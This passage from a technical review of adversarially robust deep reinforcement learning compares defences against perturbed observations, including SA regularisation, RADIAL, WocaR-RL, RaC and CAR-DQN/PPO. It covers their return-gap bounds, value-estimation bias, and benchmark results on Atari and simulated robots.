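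The gradient of this divergence is zero at $\hat s=s$, so an ordinary gradient search that starts from the true state never leaves it. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use a convex relaxation. With PPO, the noisy search gave the more robust agents, although it can underestimate the shift. The lowest scores under attack were 1403 with the search and 1224 with the relaxation on Hopper, 2468 and 2076 on Walker2d, and 6074 and 4690 on Humanoid. Ordinary PPO agents fell to between 733 and 914. A stronger guarantee on the penalty therefore doesn't always produce a better policy, perhaps because a loose bound also penalises shifts that no report could cause.

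Training on attacked observations worked much worse. A Hopper agent attacked in half of its training steps scored 174 even when nothing disturbed it.

### Bounding the training loss

RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced in 2021, uses the lower and upper output limits together. It mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

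$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nominal}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

For a DQN, one version of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. Let $T$ be the usual Bellman target, $a$ the action taken, and $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ the limits over the perturbation set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{(T-\underline Q(s,a))^2,(T-\overline Q(s,a))^2\big\}+\sum_{b\neq a}\max\big\{(Q(s,b)-\underline Q(s,b))^2,(Q(s,b)-\overline Q(s,b))^2\big\}\Big]$$

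The term for the taken action bounds the loss, because a squared error is always largest at one end of a range. With a target of 10 and limits of 7 and 11, no allowed report can produce a squared error above 9. The sum covers the actions not taken and has no counterpart in the ordinary loss. It tightens the limits on those actions, which the bounding term does not constrain. If those limits stayed wide, an attack could still make another action rank above the preferred one.

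This bounds the training error, which isn't the same as bounding the lost reward. The target also assumes that the agent sees the next state correctly.

Oikarinen and colleagues got better results for DQN from another version, which penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b d_b\,\max\big\{0,\;\overline Q(s,b)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_b\big\}\Big],\qquad d_b=\max\{0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\}$$

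Suppose the taken action is worth 10 with a lower limit of 7, and another action is worth 6 with an upper limit of 8. The overlap plus margin is $8-7+2=3$, and the weight of 4 makes the loss 12. If the other action were worth 9.9 with an upper limit of 11, the ranges would overlap more, but the loss would be only about 0.4, because confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. Unlike the SA-DQN regulariser, this loss is zero when the perturbation set contains only the true state.

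The overlap loss needs a separate output for each action, so RADIAL uses a bound again for PPO with continuous actions. An action's advantage is the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average in that state, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. RADIAL replaces an action's probability with its lower limit if the advantage is positive and with its upper limit if the advantage is negative. For example, if an attack could reduce the probability of an action with an advantage of 2 from 0.5 to 0.3, RADIAL scores the action as if its probability were 0.3. The estimate is conservative because a single report may not be able to push every action to its harmful limit, and the resulting "probabilities" needn't add up to 1.

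The same limits can also be used for testing. To compute Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy worst-case reward, the tester lists the actions that the limits allow at each step and takes the one that the network rates lowest. This needs only one pass through the episode, but the resulting score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case reward. It can be too low because the list may include actions that no perturbed observation can induce, or too high because the greedy choice may miss a more damaging long-term plan.

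### From changed actions to lost reward

Andam and colleagues connect these losses to the return. Let $\nu$ be the most damaging adversary, and let

$$D(s)=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|\nu(s))\big|$$

be the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. It ranges from 0, when the attack changes nothing, to 1, when the two sets of likely actions don't overlap. Writing $J$ for the expected discounted return from the start, they prove that

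$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)\;\le\;\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D(s)\big]$$

where $d^\pi$ weights states by how often the undisturbed agent visits them, with later visits discounted.

One can derive this by imagining two copies of the agent, one attacked and one not, that start together and make the same random choices whenever possible. In state $s$ they can pick the same action with probability $1-D(s)$, and as long as they do, they stay in the same state and earn the same rewards. The probability that they first separate at step $t$ is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s_t)]$. After that, their rewards can differ by at most $2\max|R|$ per step, which adds up to

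$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,2\max|R|=\gamma^t\,\frac{2\max|R|}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying this by the probability of separating at step $t$ and summing over all steps gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)\le\frac{2\max|R|}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s_t)]$$

The sum equals $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)]/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the theorem.

Andam and colleagues derive the same constant differently. They start from a general inequality for two policies and add two terms. The first, from choosing different actions in the same states, is at most $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance. The second, from reaching different states, is at most $2\gamma\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first term. Correcting this raises the constant only slightly, from 19,802 to 20,000 for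 $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1. Replacing the largest distance in any state with the average matters more, because a single rarely visited state no longer determines the bound.

A constant of 20,000 is still very large. With these rewards, every return is between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if the average distance is below $200/20{,}000=0.01$ (in general, $1-\gamma$). In the torque example, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a distance of about 0.08 and a bound of about 1,600, eight times the largest possible gap. Keeping the distance below 0.01 would require a shift of less than about 0.0125.

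The bound can't be made much tighter without more information about the environment. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent keeps choosing the right action, but one wrong action leads to a reward of −1 at every step from then on. If an attack changes the action with probability 0.001 per step, the true gap is 18.2 and the bound is 20. In most tasks a mistake does less lasting harm, and the bound is far too high. Liang and colleagues make the same objection to regularisation as to per-step limits. Two policies can react equally little to false reports while one of them passes closer to danger, yet the formula gives both the same bound because it contains only the size of the reaction and the largest reward.

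The bound also fails to cover deterministic policies in practice. Andam and colleagues report nominal scores for deterministic versions of their trained agents, which always take the mean action. For such an agent, $D(s)$ is 1 whenever an attack changes the action, however slightly.

### Where RADIAL and the worst-case critic fit

Andam and colleagues derive a similar bound that contains RADIAL's loss for PPO:

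$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi\circ\nu}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)]$$

where $A^\pi$ is the advantage. The term with the advantage is RADIAL's objective. It measures how bad the attacked choices are in states that the undisturbed agent visits. The distance term, which is the SA penalty again, allows for the attacked agent ending up in other states. Andam and colleagues take this as the reason why adding SA to RADIAL improves robustness.

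However, this bound is usually looser than the simpler one. With RADIAL's pessimistic probabilities, the advantage term is never negative. The constant in front of the distance is also larger than before whenever one wrong action can lower the return by more than about $1.01\max|R|$, which can easily happen in a task where a fall ends the episode. The theorem shows that the two penalties can appear in one bound, but not that training on both gives a smaller gap than training on the SA penalty alone.

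The case for the worst-attack critic of WocaR-RL is weaker still. Let $A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ be the advantage computed from worst-case values. Andam and colleagues' bound for the critic is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)]$$

But the gap exactly equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)]$ under the same averages, by a standard identity that they also use. So if $G$ is the gap and $U$ is the simpler bound, the inequality is $G\le -G+2U$. Adding $G$ to both sides and halving gives $G\le U$, which is the earlier theorem, so the critic adds no new information about the gap.

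Another theorem in the same work gives the critic a real role. When training moves from policy $\pi_k$ to $\pi$, the worst-case return changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\;a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]-\frac{2\max|A^{\pi_k}_{\text{wc}}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}[D(s)]$$

minus a further penalty for the difference between the two policies. The critic's term averages over $a\sim\pi$, the actions that the agent takes when it sees the true state. Raising this term teaches the agent to choose actions that remain good if attacks follow. It doesn't stop a false report from making the agent choose something else right now, and the distance term is what accounts for that.

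### A learned weight instead of a fixed one

All these methods multiply the robustness loss by a weight $\lambda$. The agent remains fragile if the weight is too low and ignores useful information in its observations if it is too high. The right value depends on the task. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, sets the SA weight to 0.3 for Hopper and Walker2d but 0.03 for HalfCheetah.

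Andam and colleagues' RaC ("robustness as a constraint") methods adjust $\lambda$ during training. They maximise the nominal return while requiring the gap to stay below a tolerance $\Delta$, and replace the unknown gap with one of the upper bounds, $C(\pi)$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\}$$

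where $\rho$ is a step size. The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint. It rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, and training with a fixed weight is the special case in which it never moves. RaC-SA uses the simpler bound and RaC-Radial the one with RADIAL's term. Both set $\Delta$ to a fraction $\tau$ of the current return, such as 20 per cent. RaC-Mono instead requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next, and estimates the change with the critic.

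If the bound in the constraint held exactly, satisfying the constraint would guarantee that the gap stayed within the tolerance. The implementation loses this guarantee. It estimates the largest reward or advantage from recent experience, and the estimate may be below the true maximum. It also omits the terms for the difference between successive policies and relies on PPO's own limit on updates instead. Andam and colleagues calculate how far this omission could let RaC-SA overshoot its tolerance. With the constant of 20,000 and an average distance of 0.01 between successive policies, the permitted overshoot is 400, twice the largest possible gap.

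The size of the constant also makes it unclear how the multiplier behaves. With a return of 50 and a tolerance of 20 per cent, $\Delta$ is 10, and the constraint holds only if the average distance is at most 0.0005. If training never brings the distance that low, $\lambda$ rises to its cap, which the researchers set between 0.05 and 1, and then acts as a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues show that the agents' returns converge, but they don't report how $\lambda$ changed. They also rescale the two gradients to equal length before applying $\lambda$, which keeps the large constant from dominating the policy update and may account for some of the improvement.

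### Eight methods against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained agents on three simulated robots for 2 million steps each. For each method and robot, they used 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers, which follow the gradient of an action-value network trained for the purpose. These 2,328 attackers came from 776 settings with three random seeds each. Earlier evaluations had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Every attack ran for 1,000 episodes, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000 CPU-hours.

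The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack and its standard deviation over episodes. The returns are averages over the middle half of the episodes, so the worst quarter doesn't affect them.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 ± 162 | 3317 / 596 ± 499 | 6403 / 185 ± 1907 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4786 / 4397 ± 67 | 3147 / 1151 ± 48 | 4800 / 4444 ± 842 |
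| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 ± 204 | 2782 / 1157 ± 190 | 4434 / 1603 ± 1336 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 ± 533 | 3487 / 859 ± 52 | 3114 / 543 ± 658 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5272 / 4614 ± 130 | 2877 / 1054 ± 864 | 4588 / 3977 ± 1357 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 ± 1195 | 2617 / 1487 ± 314 | 5585 / 4644 ± 1333 |
| SA | 4903 / 3796 ± 92 | 3555 / 1129 ± 917 | 6129 / 401 ± 2097 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 ± 93 | 2276 / 1074 ± 717 | 5763 / 3866 ± 1335 |

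With the critic alone, the HalfCheetah agent's return fell from 5666 to −89 under attack. Adding the SA term lowered its nominal return to 4786 but raised its attacked return to 4397. Walker2d shows the same pattern. On Hopper, the SA term roughly doubled the attacked return, but the agent still lost almost two thirds of its nominal return.

Using the critic alone gave the lowest return under attack on all three robots. This fits the theory, since the critic ranks actions by their long-term safety but does little to stop a false report from changing the action. The ranking may also be less useful when the agent is easy to mislead, because almost every action then leads to states where the adversary can do great harm.

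The loss that Andam and colleagues label WocaR-RL contains only the critic's term and omits the original regulariser, so their test doesn't evaluate WocaR-RL as Liang and colleagues designed it. The test also has no undefended PPO agent for comparison, so it can't show whether the critic alone helped.

The test also doesn't show that the SA penalty is enough without a critic. On Walker2d, SA alone fell from 6129 to 401 and RADIAL alone from 3114 to 543, while each combination with SA stayed near 4000 or above. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also reports that regularisation alone didn't improve performance against strong attacks. But the SA agent's penalty weight on Walker2d may have been too small. Andam and colleagues tried weights up to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues had searched up to 1 and *RobustRLlib* uses 0.3 for this robot. Weights from different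 implementations may not be directly comparable, though.

RaC methods had the highest return under attack on every robot, with RaC-SA leading on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on Hopper and Walker2d. In other cases the learned multiplier lowered returns. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under attack was 3728, below both RADIAL with SA (4614) and RADIAL alone (4028). On Hopper, RaC-SA was slightly below SA under attack, and its nominal return was 2276, compared with 3555 for SA. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's return under attack was only 1603, compared with 4444 for the fixed-weight combination of critic and SA. Many of the other differences, such as RaC-Radial's lead of 200 over that combination on Walker2d, are small compared with the spread between episodes.

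Even with a learned multiplier, the tolerance still needs tuning. Under Robust Sarsa attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with a tolerance of 10 per cent, 4680 with 20 per cent and 3769 with 50 per cent. The scores in the main comparison match results for different tolerances on different robots. For RaC-SA, they match 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, where the agent lost only 4 per cent of its return under attack, and 10 per cent on Walker2d, where it lost 33 per cent. The tolerance is supposed to cap the loss, but it evidently doesn't predict it. The two needn't agree exactly, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns and the scores are undiscounted.

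The way Andam and colleagues selected agents probably makes all the attacked returns too high. They chose agents with good nominal returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the agent that did best. The reported spreads cover episodes of that one agent, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The RaC agents also trained against the full perturbation size from the start, while the fixed-weight agents reached it only after three quarters of training. Without a test that changes one factor at a time, the gains can't be credited to the learned multiplier alone.

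## How approximation error spreads through worst-case values

DQN, RADIAL and WocaR-RL's worst-attack critic learn from targets that contain their own estimates, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. If the update also takes the highest or lowest estimate, the errors tend to push values up or down, respectively.

### Maxima drift up, minima drift down

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest estimate is 1.54 and the lowest is -1.54. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its target, so its values drift up, while a worst-attack critic uses the lowest, so its values drift down.

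The bias is only 0.56 with two actions instead of ten, and it disappears with one. A loose convex relaxation can therefore lower a critic's values because it may add actions that really are worse and because it increases the number of noisy estimates in the minimum.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the upward drift of Q-learning in 1993, as van Hasselt and colleagues recount. Let the errors of $m$ equally good actions be spread uniformly between $-e$ and $e$. On average, $m$ random points divide this range into $m+1$ equal gaps, so the highest point lies one gap, or $2e/(m+1)$, below $e$. After discounting, the target is too high by

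$$\gamma\Big(e-\frac{2e}{m+1}\Big)=\gamma e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With ten actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the bias is $0.81e$. If every state added the same bias and nothing corrected it, values would be $81e$ too high. The bias is smaller when the actions differ clearly in value, because noise rarely changes which action has the highest estimate.

Taking the maximum of estimated action values can cause overestimation even when the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors for $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is $C$, the highest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high. For ten actions and $C=1$, the smallest possible bias is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low. A worst-attack critic that took the minimum of these ten estimates would be 3 too low.

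A robust agent takes both a minimum and a maximum, since it picks the action whose worst-case estimate is highest. Suppose ten actions lead to ten different states, all true values are 0, and the adversary can induce any of ten further actions in each state. The worst-case estimates average −1.54, but the highest of them, which the agent picks, averages about −0.7. If the adversary can induce only two actions in each state, the estimate the agent picks is about 0.7 too high on average. A critic that is conservative on average can thus be optimistic about the action the agent chooses.

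### Separating choice from evaluation

The maximum is biased because the same noisy numbers select the action and supply its value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. One set selects the action and the other evaluates it:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

$Q_1$ selects the action and $Q_2$ evaluates it. If $Q_1$ overestimates an action's value by chance, $Q_2$ probably doesn't. The bias disappears when all actions are equally good. Otherwise a small downward bias remains. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 8 and $Q_1$ selects the worse one a fifth of the time, the evaluation averages 9.6 instead of 10.

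The same method, in which one critic picks the lowest-valued action and another estimates its value, could stop a worst-attack critic's estimates from drifting down, but the remaining error would be upward. If the adversary can induce actions worth 2 and 4, and the first critic picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, the second returns 2.4 on average, which is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case, 2.

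Double DQN uses the current network to select the action and an older copy to evaluate it, so it doesn't need to train a second network. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests on six Atari games, its estimates were much closer than DQN's to the returns the agents earned. DQN's scores fell when it began to overestimate, while Double DQN learned more steadily.

However, the copy shares many of the current network's errors. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN with two versions that train both sets of estimates. Nagarajan and colleagues ran each method five times on 57 Atari games and compared predicted values with the discounted returns the agents then earned. Double DQN still overestimated. A version with two output layers on a shared network overestimated slightly less, and one with two separate networks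 mostly underestimated. Both new versions scored higher than Double DQN overall, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove less overestimation caused the higher scores.

Separating the estimates further made training less reliable. In a subset of 11 games, two networks that learned from separate stores of experience did poorly in almost all of them. When two networks with a shared store received twice as many updates, their values in BattleZone diverged downwards. Underestimation can therefore compound just as overestimation can, which matters for a critic whose estimates already drift down.

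### Actions the agent rarely tries

Errors also arise without noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten actions at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The fitted curves were least accurate where the samples were far apart. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but was less accurate between them. The maximum over the ten curves was too high almost everywhere.

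Further experience corrects such errors unevenly. An ordinary agent tries an action it overrates, earns less than predicted and lowers the estimate. It avoids an action it underrates, so the underestimate can last until random exploration corrects it.

With an adversary, value errors matter even for actions that the agent almost never chooses on true observations, such as steering off the road. If the network overrates such an action, the critic's minimum falls on some other action and the state looks safer than it is. The agent gets little evidence of the mistake until a false observation makes it leave the road. If the network underrates a harmless action, a safe state looks dangerous, so the agent stays away and collects no data that would correct the error. Lack of data can therefore make a worst-case estimate too high or too low.

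### A small average error can hide a large weakness

Suppose a value function is wrong by 1 in one state out of 10,000 and exact everywhere else. Its average error is 0.0001, but its largest error is 1. Without an adversary, an agent that visits all states equally often reaches the misvalued state once in 10,000 steps on average. If the error makes a harmful action look best in that state, an adversary can trigger the action by reporting that state whenever the true state is within range.

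A few bad states can be within reach of every true state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an agent on a line from −1 to 1. At position $s$, stepping right earns $s$ and stepping left earns $-s$ (up to a constant factor, taken here as 1). The best policy heads for the nearer end, and the two actions tie only at 0.

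If $\gamma=0.99$ and the estimated values are correct except that the better action's value is 100 too low on intervals $10^{-7}$ wide and 0.01 apart, the agent prefers the wrong action on those intervals. They cover only 1/100,000 of the line, so the average error in the better action's value is 0.001 and an undisturbed agent plays almost perfectly. But an adversary that can shift the reported position by 0.01 can always move it into one of these intervals, and so can cause a wrong step in every state.

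A limit on the largest error rules this out. The values of the two actions differ by more than $2|s|$, so if every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the agent can rank them wrongly only within 0.05 of the tie. An adversary with a range of 0.01 extends the vulnerable zone to states within 0.06 of the tie, or 6 per cent of the line.

Li and colleagues show that the problem exists for every $L^p$ norm with finite $p$, including the average absolute error ($p=1$) and the root-mean-square error ($p=2$). Only the maximum norm, $L^\infty$, avoids it in their example. The theorem shows that a small average error doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that ordinary training must produce such narrow regions of error. A given network's output can't change infinitely fast as its input changes, but PA-AD defeated a DQN on Pong with tiny pixel changes, which shows how fast the output can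 change in practice.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust

Accurate values protect an agent only if the best action at the false observation is also the best one at the true state. Li and colleagues make this their consistency assumption. With $Q^*$ for the optimal values without an adversary, it requires

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every } \hat s\in B(s)$$

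and for every state $s$. An extended version of the work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, builds the condition into the problem by forbidding reports that would change the best action.

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is best against the strongest adversary in every state. It takes the same action whatever the adversary reports, so its worst-case value equals its nominal value. No other policy can do better under attack, because an attacked agent's behavior still amounts to some policy over the true states, and no policy earns more than the optimal nominal value. The three-state problem in which no policy was best in every state violates the assumption, because its adversary can make the agent confuse states that call for different actions.

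If the assumption holds, an agent can be robust without giving up any nominal reward. An agent that has learned $Q^*$ exactly has nothing more to learn about the adversary, so any fragility in a learned agent comes only from approximation error.

Li and colleagues' own proof uses an operator that picks the action at the false observation and evaluates it at the true state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{car}}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{b}Q(\hat s,b)\big)\Big]$$

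Unlike the worst-case operator for a fixed policy, this operator is not a contraction. Its policy changes with $Q$, so a tiny change in $Q$ can flip the chosen action and change the target by a large amount. If the consistency assumption holds and rewards and transitions vary smoothly, repeated updates still approach $Q^*$ to within $2\gamma wL/(1-\gamma)$, where $w$ is the width of the perturbation set and $L$ limits how fast the updated values change from state to state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $w=0.004$ and $L=100$, this bound is about 79, which is a weak guarantee when returns lie between −100 and 100.

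### States near a tie

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions to the assumption are rare. Every exception lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where actions tie for best or where the values jump. If the values are continuous and only finitely many states have ties, the exceptions fill a volume proportional to $\epsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which is tiny when $d$ is large.

But ties usually form a boundary rather than isolated points, because two actions tie when their values are equal, which is a single condition on the state. In a unit square with $\epsilon=0.01$, the exceptions around a straight boundary across the square cover 2 per cent of the area, compared with about 0.03 per cent around one isolated tie. Adding dimensions doesn't shrink the boundary's share. Jumps in value can also form boundaries, for example along the edge of a cliff.

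A small exceptional region can still greatly reduce the return. Suppose the agent on the line knows $Q^*$ exactly, moves 0.02 per step and starts at 0.01. Without an attack, it walks to the right-hand end and earns a discounted return of about 79. Suppose instead that an adversary can shift the reported position by up to 0.02. It reports −0.01 and the agent steps left to −0.01, then it reports 0.01 and the agent steps right again. The agent loses 0.01 at every step, for a discounted return of −1, while a policy that always steps right would still earn 79 from the same start. The adversary can reverse the agent's choice on only 2 per cent of the line, but it can keep the agent there forever. Each mistake there reduces the return only slightly, because the two actions are almost equally good, but the adversary can make the agent repeat it indefinitely.

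The assumption is most plausible for images. Li and colleagues show attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the ball, cars and trucks have not moved, so the best action is the same. It is less plausible for a robot, because an error in a joint angle describes a different posture. The existence theorem also assumes a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, the best torque usually changes slightly whenever the angle does, so the requirement that the best action stay identical fails almost everywhere.

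### Bellman error as a stand-in for value error

An agent can't measure its distance from $Q^*$, because $Q^*$ is unknown. Training reduces the Bellman error instead. In the maximum norm, the two are related. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the Bellman operator that takes the best next action,

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty+\|\mathcal{T}Q-\mathcal{T}Q^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty+\gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$$

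and therefore

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Q-\mathcal{T}Q\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a largest Bellman error of 0.01 guarantees that no value is off by more than 1.

The average Bellman error does not limit the largest value error. Li and colleagues add a narrow bump of height $h$ to the correct values of states on a line. This creates Bellman errors only on the bump and in the narrow regions that lead onto it in one step. Narrowing the bump can bring the average Bellman error arbitrarily close to zero, but the largest value error remains $h$.

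Even the maximum norm is an imperfect guide. If every value is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01, because the target is also too high, by 0.99. If a state's value is too high by 1 and the next state's is too low by 1, the Bellman error is 1.99. Both functions have a largest value error of 1, yet their Bellman errors differ by a factor of 199. The first function ranks all actions correctly because its error is the same everywhere, but the second may not.

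The agent can estimate Bellman errors only from states that it visits. Li and colleagues weight each error by how often the agent visits the state and takes the action, and their guarantee requires this frequency to stay above some positive minimum. They argue that random exploration ensures this. But random exploration doesn't ensure that the agent reaches every state, even though it gives every action a chance in the states the agent does reach.

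### A loss that can be trained

CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) aims to minimise the largest Bellman error over all states and all allowed observations. This requires a target for each false observation $\hat s$, but the environment only shows what follows from the true state. CAR-DQN therefore uses the true state's target for the whole perturbation set. For a recorded step $i$, the loss is

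$$\ell_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|$$

where $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the network. Apart from squaring, this is the term for the taken action in RADIAL's first loss. The search for the maximum uses either PGD or interval bounds.

The substitution adds an error of at most the amount the target varies over the perturbation set. Li and colleagues warn that once the training loss falls below this amount, reducing the loss further may increase the true objective.

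The largest loss in a batch would use only one recorded step and waste the rest. CAR-DQN uses a weighted sum instead, with weights

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

If two steps have losses of 1 and 3, setting $\lambda=1$ gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, only the largest loss counts, and as $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach equality.

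### Results on Atari

Li and colleagues trained all agents for 4.5 million steps, starting from the same ordinary DQN. The table shows the nominal score, followed by the score under a ten-step PGD attack of 1/255 per pixel. All four robust methods used convex relaxation.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
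| BankHeist | 1236 / 1232 | 1342 / 1342 | 1315 / 1312 | 1350 / 1348 |
| RoadRunner | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

CAR-DQN's scores barely fell under attack, as the theory predicts when the consistency assumption holds. But RADIAL did about as well in every game except RoadRunner. The choice of loss mattered more when training used PGD instead of the relaxation. With PGD training, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 under attack on RoadRunner, while SA-DQN scored 20,482.

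Larger attacks changed the ranking. At 3/255 on RoadRunner, RADIAL scored 42,162 and CAR-DQN 28,588, although both had trained at 1/255. When both trained at 3/255, CAR-DQN scored 43,578 and RADIAL 35,082. These scores are optimistic estimates of worst-case performance because the Atari tests used only attacks that treat each step separately. In Liang and colleagues' tests on RoadRunner, a learned attack of 3/255 removed most of WocaR-RL's score.

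Li and colleagues also trained DQNs on average and root-mean-square Bellman errors to test whether the maximum norm is necessary. On RoadRunner, these agents scored 43,795 and 30,620 without an attack, and both scored 0 with one. CAR-DQN scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 with one. But the two averaged losses, as defined, contain no search for damaging observations, so the comparison changes both the norm and whether training includes that search.

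A different experiment separates them. With $\lambda=\infty$, CAR-DQN still searches each perturbation set but gives every recorded step the same weight:

| Game, under PGD | Largest loss only ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=1$ | Equal weights ($\lambda=\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Freeway | 31.5 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1289 | 1357 | 1316 |
| RoadRunner | 24,540 | 48,230 | 36,760 |

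Equal weights kept most of the robustness in every game, so most of the benefit comes from searching around each state. Giving more weight to the worst steps helped further, especially on RoadRunner. Using only the largest loss, which is closest to the maximum norm in the theory, gave the lowest score there.

### The policy version and the simulated robots

Li and colleagues extend the argument to PPO. One can view a PPO update as moving the policy towards an improved one that favours actions with a positive advantage. Ordinary PPO reduces the divergence between these two policies, averaged over visited states. As with values, this average can be tiny even when an adversary can mislead the policy in every state. Limiting the largest divergence confines this vulnerability to states where actions are nearly tied.

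For each recorded action, CAR-PPO uses PGD or a noisy gradient method to search for the false observation that lowers PPO's objective the most, then gives the worst cases more weight. RADIAL also scores actions at their most harmful probability, but it gets that probability from certified limits instead of a search.

The table compares nominal returns with the lowest average return under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD:

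| Robot | PPO | SA | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | CAR-PPO (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 3518 / 1286 | 3254 / 993 | 3629 / 1171 | 3711 / 1652 |
| Walker2d | 4622 / 336 | 4875 / 997 | 2531 / 426 | 4226 / 1064 | 4755 / 4303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 4780 / 1443 | 4739 / 1327 | 4723 / 2270 | 5053 / 4860 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 5367 / 2355 | 4358 / 2364 | 4069 / 1830 | 5029 / 3099 |

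CAR-PPO had the highest return under attack on every robot, with little or no loss of nominal return. Attacks still reduced its return by more than half on Hopper and by more than a third on Ant. These gaps between nominal and robust return could be due to approximation error, a failure of the consistency assumption, or both.

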